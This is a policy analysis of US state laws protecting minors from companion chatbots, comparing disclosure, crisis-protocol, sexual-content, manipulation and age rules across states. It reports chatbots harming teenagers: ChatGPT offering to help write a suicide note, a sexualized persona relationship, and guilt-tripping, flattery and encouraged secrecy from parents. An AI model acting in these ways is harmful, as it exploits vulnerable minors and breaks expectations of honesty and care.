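# Forecasting which child-safety rules for chatbots will spread and which will stall

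## Companion chatbots, minors and the rules in question

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used to hold an ongoing, human-like relationship with a user. The user may talk with it for months and come to treat it as a friend, partner or confidant. Since 2025, US states have passed laws to protect minors (people under 18, though some laws set another age) who talk with such systems. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, according to Ambrose (2026), *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Most bills in American legislatures die, and companies or their trade groups can go to court to challenge those that pass. How far a rule gets depends on politics, constitutional law and which products it covers.

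### Companions and assistants

Character.AI and Replika are two well-known chatbots sold for companionship. On Character.AI, users create or talk with AI "characters", including fictional figures and celebrities. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) say that constant availability, personalization, memory, roleplay and emotionally responsive language make such systems socially engaging. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Posters described comfort and a place to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and trouble in their school and social lives. They felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the companion even though they knew it was artificial. People choose to post on Reddit, so the study cannot show how common such attachment is, but it does raise a doubt about the simplest rule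 on legislators' lists, a notice that the user is talking with an AI.

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot meant for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The features listed above do not distinguish it from a companion, because assistants are also available at any hour, and the leading ones can remember earlier conversations and play a character on request. Studies of companion chatbots differ on whether to include assistants. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) covers five apps that companies market as companions and leaves out ChatGPT, though it acknowledges that some people use ChatGPT in the same way. *What Parents Can See* (2026) includes assistants for that reason. In its data from the Reddit forum r/teenagers, terms for general-purpose assistants appear 1,612 times and Character.AI appears 570 times, though many of the mentions of assistants may be about uses such as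 homework rather than companionship.

Teenagers often use the same chatbot for schoolwork and for reassurance. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he has chatbots write practice test questions (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

Legislators can define companion chatbots by how they are marketed, which leaves out the product most teenagers use, or by what the software can do, which covers homework helpers and perhaps a shop's customer-service bot. Some of the laws enacted in 2026 already contain wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

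### How many teenagers use them, and for what

The newest national figures are in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, published on 27 October 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advocates for children's safety online, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds had used one. The survey questions combined chatbots and companions, so the results don't show how many teenagers use each.

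The best source for that split is a year older. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, which ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. It found that 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot, 9% Character.AI and 3% Claude. Character.AI was the only dedicated companion platform among the six. Its use was twice as common in households with incomes under $75,000 (14%) as in richer ones (7%). The 9% probably overstates its reach today, because the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, just after the survey. Robb, a co-author of Common Sense Media's research on companions, noted the ban in a presentation.

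Much higher numbers circulate, mostly because definitions and samples differ. Legislators and journalists often repeat that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion. That figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers that counted ChatGPT and Claude whenever respondents used them "as companions". It therefore measures a kind of use and is weak evidence about the market for companion apps. In *I am here for you* (2025), 58% of the adolescents sampled had used a companion platform such as Character.AI, Replika or Chai. But 90% of them had also used ChatGPT, compared with 59% in Pew's survey, which suggests that the sample contained unusually keen users.

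As for what teenagers do with chatbots, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, drew on the same Pew survey:

| Use | Share of US teenagers aged 13–17 |
| --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 57% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% |
| Casual conversation | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% |

Six months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reported much higher figures. It surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026 and found that 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15, and 48% of those aged 16 and 17, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI. That is roughly 35% and 44% of everyone in those age groups, at least about three times Pew's 12%. Use may have grown over the winter, but the difference in wording probably matters more, since a teenager can mention a personal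 problem without thinking of the reply as emotional support. Much of this use is also occasional. Across all ages surveyed, only 13% of AI users discussed feelings or problems with an AI every week, and only 5% of children would take such a matter to a chatbot before a person.

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to analyze 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.9% contained any mental-health content, a 23-fold difference. If a law attaches duties to "mental health" conversations, the number it covers will similarly depend on how it defines the term.

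A companion law that covers only dedicated apps would therefore probably miss most of the teenagers who confide in a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In the survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these, 63% had told no one, so parents would often be unaware too.

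### Three deaths

Legislators took up companion chatbots because of the deaths of several teenagers. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after telling a Character.AI chatbot 55 times that she felt suicidal, according to an overview by Rogers (2026) for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long and sexualized relationship with a Character.AI persona. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, whose replies included an offer to help write his suicide note. All three families sued. Rogers found that lawmakers cited such deaths in virtually every hearing on AI.

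Two of the three children used a companion platform and the third used a general-purpose assistant, so a law covering only companion platforms would not have applied to the third case. It is still unclear whether chatbots harm teenagers' mental health more generally, but legislators have already acted. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students in schools and districts enrolled in its programs. Those who used AI for emotional support or companionship were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to distress or distressed students turn to AI.

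### From a bill to a changed product

No federal law governed AI systems or the companies that develop them as of September 2026, according to NPR, so state legislatures have written most of the rules so far. Congress could still pass a law, which could preempt, or override, state laws. Federal agencies have narrower powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand information from companies and bring cases, but it can write new rules only as far as Congress has authorized it to. Courts can block enforcement of a chatbot law with an injunction, often while a case is pending.

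A state rule starts as a bill, sometimes copied from a model bill that an organisation drafts for legislators in many states to introduce. Committees can amend the bill or stop it from advancing. If the legislature passes it, the governor can sign or veto it. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots and child safety, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill. A signed law usually takes effect some months later; SB 243 did so on 1 January 2026. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, usually enforces it.

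The path has four stages, and a rule can fail at any of them.

1. *Enacted.* The legislature has passed the rule and the governor has signed it, let it become law unsigned, or lost a veto fight.
2. *In force.* The start date has passed and no court is blocking the rule.
3. *Enforced.* An attorney general, a regulator or a private plaintiff has used the rule against a company, whether the case ended in a fine, a settlement or a judgment.
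4. *Built into products.* Companies have changed what a minor sees or can do.

Companies sometimes change their products before a rule takes effect. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors after lawsuits, while SB 243 was not yet in force. Spillover is a change that a rule causes for products, users or places it does not legally cover, as when a company shows a notice required in one state to users in all fifty.

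### Spread and stall

Forecasts need outcomes that anyone can check. A rule has *spread* if, by 31 December 2028, it is federal law, or is law and not blocked by a court in at least 20 states. It has *stalled* if, by that date, it is law and unblocked in fewer than ten states and is not federal law. Anything in between is *partial spread*. A law signed in 2028 counts even if it takes effect in 2029. The thresholds are a convention, but they have a practical basis, since a national company can treat nine states as exceptions more easily than twenty.

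Suppose a hypothetical rule requires companion chatbots to shut minors out between midnight and 6 a.m., and 22 states enact it by the summer of 2028, enough to count as spreading. A trade association then sues, arguing that the curfew restricts lawful speech, and judges grant injunctions in 13 of those states. The rule has now stalled, with only nine states left, although 22 legislatures voted for it. In those nine, companies rely on whatever birth date a user types in, so the attorneys general cannot tell which midnight users are minors and bring no cases. One large company may still find a single version of its app cheaper to run than two, and apply the curfew nationwide to every account registered to a teenager. The rule would then reach many of the children it was meant for, despite the injunctions and the lack of enforcement.

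### The kinds of rule

Nine kinds of rule recur in the bills and laws.

| Kind of rule | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Non-human disclosure | Requires a notice, given once or repeatedly, that the user is talking with an AI |
| Crisis protocol | Requires a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | Bars a chatbot from producing sexual material for a minor or soliciting it from one |
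| Limits on emotional manipulation and engagement features | Bars such things as simulated affection, claims to have feelings, and rewards for staying longer |
| Parental tools | Requires controls with which a parent can set time limits, adjust privacy settings or switch features off |
| Age assurance | Requires some method of establishing a user's age, from checking a document to estimating age from a face or behaviour |
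| Risk assessment and audit | Requires a company to examine its product for dangers to minors, or to let an outsider examine it |
| Exclusion of minors | Bars companies from offering some or all companion chatbots to minors |
| Private right of action | Lets individuals, and not only the state, sue over a violation |

Bills with the same kind of rule vary a good deal. Of the bills Rogers surveyed in January 2026, Florida's called for a disclosure at the start of a session and every 30 minutes after that, while one in Arizona would have kept a notice on screen throughout any conversation with a minor. Most crisis protocols only referred the user to a hotline, but the SAFE BOT Act, a bill in Congress, would also have required the company to alert the minor's parent. Mild and strict versions both count towards a rule's total, so a rule may spread in its weakest form.

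A disclosure rule adds a message and leaves the rest of the product unchanged. Limits on manipulation and engagement are design restrictions, which change how the product behaves and perhaps affect why some users come back. Exclusion rules go further still, such as the bills in Maine and Nebraska that would have barred companies from offering minors any chatbot with "human-like features", except a therapeutic tool prescribed by a licensed professional.

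Many of the other rules depend on age assurance, because a company that must treat minors differently has to know which users are minors or else treat every user as a minor. Bills in Florida and Missouri would have required companies to verify every user's age by official ID or another reliable method, and to link each minor's account to a parent's. Ambrose objects that such checks burden adults and force companies to collect more personal data. She would instead have parents set a child's age once on the device, which would then signal it to apps and websites. She supports parental controls and measures for conversations about suicide, but rejects age checks for all users, restrictions on content, time limits and bans.

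The private right of action belongs on the list, although it doesn't set requirements for how a chatbot behaves. Legislators can attach it to any of the other eight rules, and it lets families sue when the attorney general does not.

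## The rules most states have adopted

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws at the start of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, describe a shared structure of a few duties towards every user, usually a notice that the chatbot is an AI and controls on talk of self-harm, plus extra protections for minors. New York and Rhode Island adopted only the duties towards every user. In all twelve states the duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model.

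Three of the laws show how much the details vary. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the oldest, does not limit emotional manipulation. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) bans eight manipulation techniques. It passed the House by 74 votes to 21 and the Senate by 43 to 5. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the most demanding crisis protocol of the three.

### Which states have which rules

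| State | Duties start | Non-human disclosure | Crisis protocol | Sexual content limits | Engagement and manipulation limits | Parental tools | Ban on posing as a professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 5 Nov 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| California | 1 Jan 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawaii | By Sept 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
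| Colorado | 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oregon | 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rhode Island | 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Washington | 1 Jan 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Idaho | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iowa | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nebraska | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
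| Connecticut | 2027 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Georgia | 2027 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| **Total** | | **12** | **12** | **7 to 10** | **6 to 9** | **4 to 7** | **4 to 7** |

The uncertain entries all belong to Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii. Tobey and colleagues report that ten states, all those they cover except New York and Rhode Island, added protections for minors. These generally cover sexual content, engagement, emotional manipulation and parental controls, but they do not say which states have which protections. California, Oregon and Washington are among the ten yet have neither parental tools nor a ban on posing as a professional, so being in the group is weaker evidence that Connecticut, Georgia or Hawaii has either of those rules.

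Disclosure and crisis protocols each need eight more states to count as having spread. Injunctions in three of the twelve states would bring either rule below the lower threshold of ten.

### Why published totals differ

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Eichen and Leong counted eleven states in June 2026, when a Hawaii bill was awaiting the governor's signature. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from about the same time, puts the number of states that enacted laws in 2026 at twelve. But it lists only eleven, including New York and California, whose laws were in force by January 1, 2026, and it lists Hawaii as pending.

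The definition of a chatbot law affects the count more. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, list 16 enacted laws in 15 states because they include laws on other kinds of chatbot, which adds Maine, New Hampshire, Utah and a second New York law. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's list from April, includes a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination and a Tennessee law against AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight laws devoted to mental-health chatbots but exclude them from their twelve. Adding those eight would give 20 laws in 19 states, so a journalist could correctly report either twelve or nineteen states.

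### Notices

Suppose a 15-year-old named Leah opens a companion app at 7 p.m. one evening in February 2027 and chats without a break until 10:15. She gave her real birth date when she signed up, so the company knows she is a minor. The company's duties to her depend on whether she lives in Sacramento, Seattle or Portland.

In Seattle, she sees a notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human when she starts, and again at 8, 9 and 10. In Sacramento and Portland, the company must also tell her at the start that she is talking with an AI, but it only has to remind her every three hours, so her first reminder comes at 10. That reminder must also suggest a break, which Washington's notice need not do. If she had gone to bed at 9:45, she would have seen three notices in Seattle but only one in Sacramento or Portland.

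These laws require less disclosure to adults than to minors. Washington requires companies to notify all users that the chatbot isn't human, both at the start and every three hours. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), California and Oregon require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, and companies need not repeat it.

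Other legislatures chose variations on the same pattern:

- The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) and the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* let a company choose, for minors, between a disclaimer that stays on screen and one that appears at the start and every three hours.
- New York State's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires a notice for users of any age at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours.
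- The Rhode Island General Assembly's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026) has the same interval without the daily limit.
- Connecticut has hourly reminders for minors. Gluck and Fryc list them for Georgia and Hawaii too, but MultiState puts Georgia among the states with a three-hour interval for all users.

An earlier version of Oregon's *SB 1546* would have put the state in the hourly group, but legislators changed the interval between break reminders for minors from one hour to three before final passage.

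This rule is the easiest to test, because an investigator can open an account as a minor, keep chatting and check when the reminder appears. It is less clear when the timer restarts, because none of the three laws defines a continuing interaction. If a teenager stops for dinner and returns forty minutes later, the company may treat that as a new conversation. A teenager who uses the app in short bursts all day might then never see a three-hour reminder. In Washington, each new conversation at least brings a new notice.

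A missed notice may also cost the company nothing. Under SB 243, only someone injured by a violation can sue, and it would be hard to show that a missed notice injured anyone. Nebraska's attorney general, by contrast, can seek at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator.

It is unclear whether the notices do any good. The Reddit posters whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied already knew that their companions were artificial. A reminder could still help by interrupting a long session, which is presumably why California and Oregon attached a suggestion to take a break. But for a lonely teenager whose only confidant is a chatbot, an hourly reminder that it is not a person may deepen the loneliness without sending the teenager to anyone else. The Reddit study cannot show whether reminders help or harm, because it did not compare users who saw them with similar users who did not.

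From January 2027, chatbots will have to show minors a notice every hour in Washington and every three hours in neighboring Oregon, which will create a rough natural experiment. The comparison will work only if companies keep the two versions separate instead of showing the hourly notice to every American minor.

### Sexual content and romance

At 8:30 Leah's companion, playing her boyfriend, starts a flirtatious scene that becomes sexual, in words only. All three laws limit sexual content for known minors, but they would treat this scene differently.

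California requires the company to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against statements directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written sexual scene that doesn't directly tell the minor to do so seems to fall outside the rule. Washington's rule covers such a scene because it extends to "suggestive dialogue". Oregon's rule extends beyond images to sexual innuendo, simulated romantic interest and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor.

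The Oregon wording has a weakness, though. SB 1546 lists innuendo, romantic interest and emotional dependence as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking with a human. Suppose the chatbot tells Leah, "I'm only software, but I love you." The company could argue that nobody would think a person wrote that. Leah's lawyer would reply that legislators expressly named simulated romance, so the message is a violation despite the disclaimer. Companies could make the same argument in Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa, where the laws are structured the same way. Washington avoids the problem by banning romantic bonding with minors as a manipulation technique, whether or not anyone mistakes the chatbot for a human.

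Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa also cover statements that sexually objectify a minor. Colorado goes further by requiring a chatbot to stop engaging when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

One explicit reply does not prove a violation in most of these states. Companies must take "reasonable measures", so a dispute would be about the company's filters, its testing, and how it responded to known failures. Colorado's summary refers to "technically feasible" measures, which may require more, since a filter can be feasible but expensive.

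### Crisis talk

At 9:20 Leah writes that she wants to die. The crisis rules apply regardless of her age, and most of the twelve states prohibit a company from offering its chatbot without a crisis protocol.

California requires a protocol that aims to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Washington also requires companies to try to identify expressions of eating disorders and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from describing how to commit self-harm. In Oregon, the user must receive contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If the company has identified the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youthline, where the user could talk with other young people.

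Of the Oregon, California and Washington laws, only Oregon's directly addresses a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a hotline. It requires the company to draw on clinical expertise in deciding what further intervention the chatbot provides. In California and Washington, showing the same hotline number again may be enough, even though repeated disclosures like Juliana Peralta's were among the situations that prompted these laws. Tobey and colleagues also found escalation requirements in Colorado and Georgia.

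None of the three laws requires the company to alert a parent or have an employee review the conversation. Washington's law expressly allows an automated response.

The duty is lighter in some other states. In Nebraska and Iowa, a company must make "reasonable efforts" to refer the user to help. Idaho has the same standard, but its text mentions only suicidal ideation, so a teenager who writes about cutting herself with no wish to die may fall outside it. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect such talk as well as a referral. Rhode Island added threats of physical harm to other people. News From The States reported that Rhode Island legislators passed this bill while hesitating over more systematic regulation of AI, which may help explain why the law contains little else.

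A company with no protocol has plainly failed to comply, but whether a single missed message is also a failure is less clear. Teenagers often express despair as a joke or in slang, and a detector that catches "I want to die" may miss "lol can't do this anymore". In Nebraska, the company would probably have a good defence if its detector usually worked. Washington requires a company to implement its protocol as well as maintain one, which gives a plaintiff a slightly stronger argument.

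California will require companies to report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, and Washington and Oregon require companies to publish theirs. A high count could mean that the detector is sensitive, that many users are in trouble, or that the software mistakes things like song lyrics for signs of a crisis. It would not show how many people in crisis the company missed. A company's choice of threshold could also change its count enormously, as the choice of threshold did when McBain, Zhang and colleagues classified ChatGPT conversations.

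To find out how well chatbots handle a crisis, testers would have to send several products the same messages, from ambiguous to acute, and ask clinicians to rate the replies. They should also repeat each message, because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. None of the three laws requires companies to publish such a test. The closest provisions are in Oregon, which requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal talk, and California, which requires them for measuring it.

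### Saying goodnight

Washington and Oregon both require reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. For example, when a user types that she is going to bed, a chatbot might reply that it will be lonely all night and thought she cared. California has no such rule. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) singles out this difference in a warning to businesses that already comply with California's SB 243.

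Washington's list covers techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one:

- prompting the minor to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- feigned distress, loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave
- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
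- encouraging secrets from parents and other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The list is open-ended, so a technique that nobody has thought of yet may also count.

Oregon bars guilt-tripping at the end of a conversation, as well as rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends, whether they arrive on a fixed or a variable schedule. Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa prohibit only points or similar rewards that come at unpredictable intervals, as on a slot machine, and only when the company intends to increase engagement. A badge awarded every evening at eight would therefore be legal in Nebraska but risky in Oregon. Colorado's law bars rewards that encourage engagement and also covers emotional dependence and isolation from real-world support, according to the fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB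 26-1263* (2026).

These are the most ambitious of the common rules and the hardest to apply. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony given before the bill's final passage, objected to vague definitions and called for objective, testable requirements. Parts of the list deserve that criticism. Nobody can measure when praise becomes excessive, and a plaintiff would probably need a company's internal documents to show that it designed the praise to foster attachment. The company may not have designed it at all, since a model can learn to flatter during training if users rate flattery highly.

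The goodbye rule is much easier to test. An investigator can say goodbye to a chatbot a thousand times, in different words, and count the replies that plead with the user to stay or blame them for leaving. Neither Washington nor Oregon requires proof that anyone at the company intended those replies. The rule may therefore prove more useful in practice than the broader bans around it.

### Parental tools and false therapists

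Leah's parents have no right to parental controls under any of the three laws. They would have a limited right in Nebraska, Idaho or Iowa, where companies must offer parents of children under 13 tools to manage privacy and account settings. For older children, the company provides parental tools "as appropriate based on relevant risks", which leaves much of the decision to the company.

The firmest duty therefore concerns children below the minimum age of the most popular chatbots. Many of these children use them anyway, but a company that is certain a user is nine will more likely close the account than build controls for it. The three texts do not mention time limits either. A company that offered no tools would not comply, but a settings page that few parents ever open would probably be enough.

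The ban on posing as a professional protects adults as well as minors. In Nebraska and Idaho, a company may not knowingly and intentionally program its chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. This prohibition is narrow. If a user creates a character called Dr. Hart and the model makes up a psychology licence for him mid-conversation, the company did not program the claim. Iowa's version covers statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe the chatbot is designed to provide such care, but it still requires intent.

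Colorado has the widest version, which prohibits companies from advertising or representing their service as a licensed health-care, legal, mental-health or dietary professional. Connecticut instead restricts offering minors a companion that could foreseeably provide mental health services. Oregon has no separate ban, but companies must take reasonable measures to prevent material misrepresentations to minors about a chatbot's identity or capabilities, which would seem to include a claim to be a therapist.

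This rule has spread further than the table shows. The eight laws devoted to mental-health chatbots contain similar restrictions, and none of the states that passed them is among the four with a definite yes in the last column. If those laws count, twelve states already have the rule, and possibly fifteen.

### When a company knows that a user is a minor

Now suppose Leah entered a false birth year and registered as a 22-year-old. During the evening, she mentions tenth-grade homework and complains that she is too young to drive.

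Tobey and colleagues describe the usual trigger for the protections for minors as a company that knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. In ordinary legal usage, a company has reason to know something if the information it already holds would lead a reasonable person to infer it. The company has no duty to go looking for more. The statutes do not all use that standard, however, and the differences would matter to Leah:

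| State | When the protections for minors apply | Leah, registered as 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | The company knows the user is a minor | Probably not protected |
| Washington | The company knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Protected if the app is aimed at minors |
| Oregon | The company knows or has reason to believe it | Probably protected |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | The company knows or is reasonably certain | Uncertain |

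The answers are tentative because California, Washington and Oregon did not specify whether a company "knows" what a user has typed to its chatbot. Perhaps no employee read Leah's remark about homework, but the software processed it and may have stored it for use in later conversations. A court could find that the company had the information all along, or it could decide that knowledge requires a person, or at least a system set up to look for signs of age.

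When a rule applies only if a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor, the company has a reason not to ask users their age. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, noted that Idaho's bill contains no method for determining a user's age. Colorado and Georgia tried to close this gap by requiring companies to estimate users' ages, a form of age assurance. Georgia requires this only where the risk of access to sexually explicit features justifies it.

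In Sacramento, Leah would probably lose the break reminder and the limits on sexual content because of the false birth year. The company would have to tell her that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might think it was human. She would still get the crisis referral. She would also see the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, because California requires companies to show it to every user.

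## The stricter rules that few states have adopted

Tobey and colleagues counted their twelve states just before California and New York enacted the two most demanding laws, SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 and S 9051 on 28 October. Both states already had companion-chatbot laws, so the totals for notices and crisis protocols stay at twelve, but more states now have the less common rules. Eight to eleven states limit sexual content, eight to eleven limit engagement and manipulation, and five to eight require parental tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who co-wrote the tracker of chatbot laws, told the Associated Press that other states could use either law as a model in 2027 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

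### California's audits and time limits

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, passed its final state Senate vote 39 to 0. A parallel bill, AB 2023, had moved to the inactive file a day earlier, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

From then on, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must summarize its test results and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. It is easy to prove that a company skipped the assessment but harder to prove that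 it did a poor one, because the company chooses the tests. Tests that cover only short, polite conversations may find few risks.

Independent auditors could catch that, but for chatbots already on the market, the first audit isn't due until 1 January 2029. Further audits follow every two years, or sooner if a company plans a substantial change and finds in its own assessment that the change would raise the risk. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably spares most dedicated companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a more detailed one and can demand the full report "for cause".

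The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Both set the same deadlines, but only the longer version sets rules for auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, so the shorter version probably applies.

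The time limits will change how teenagers spend their evenings more than any audit will. By default, a company must end a child's continuous session after one hour and stop all companion chat after two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, though a company may leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

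Suppose Leah has her long evening in Sacramento in July 2027, with her real birth date and the default settings. The app cuts her off at 8. The law does not define a continuous session, so she may be able to start another at 8:01, but by about 9 she has used up her two hours. At 9:20, when she would have written that she wants to die, the chatbot is unavailable. She might tell her mother instead, tell nobody, or open another company's app, since each company counts only time on its own chatbots.

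If she writes the message at 8:20, California's new crisis rule applies. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat must notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk. If it doesn't notify a parent, it must connect her directly to a crisis line. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of reply, including claims to be conscious or capable of emotion, claims to understand the child through a special relationship, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

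Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings or prohibited replies, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. The child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

The timetable also seems to contain a mistake. SB 1119 deletes the duties towards known minors in SB 243, the 2025 law, and nothing in the text delays the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties. Leah's original evening, in February 2027, falls in this gap. A Sacramento company would then owe her little more than it owes an adult, because SB 243's three-hour break reminder and limits on sexual content would no longer apply.

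### What New York forbids

Some headlines have called New York's law a ban on chatbots for minors, including that of the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is narrower. It prohibits companies from giving minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features:

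- presenting itself as a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions
- stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure
- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
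- deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from adults and professionals
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
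- sexually explicit material

The law in effect bans companion chatbots for minors, but not all chatbots. A chatbot with none of these features may still talk with a 12-year-old about anything from volcanoes to a quarrel with a friend. It can hardly be a companion, though, because the first six items remove the persona, the relationship, the warmth and much of the memory that make a chatbot feel like one.

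The law also covers much more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", a description that fits ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It exempts customer-service bots, internal business tools, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't answer on other topics.

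The protection extends to users whose age is unknown. A company may offer the listed features to a user only after an approved age check, and a user's own claim to be an adult doesn't count. Leah's false birth year might have left her unprotected elsewhere, but it would make no difference in New York. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January 2027. The text appears to let companies remove all twelve features for everyone instead, but few will want to sell adults an assistant that can't offer an opinion or remember an allergy.

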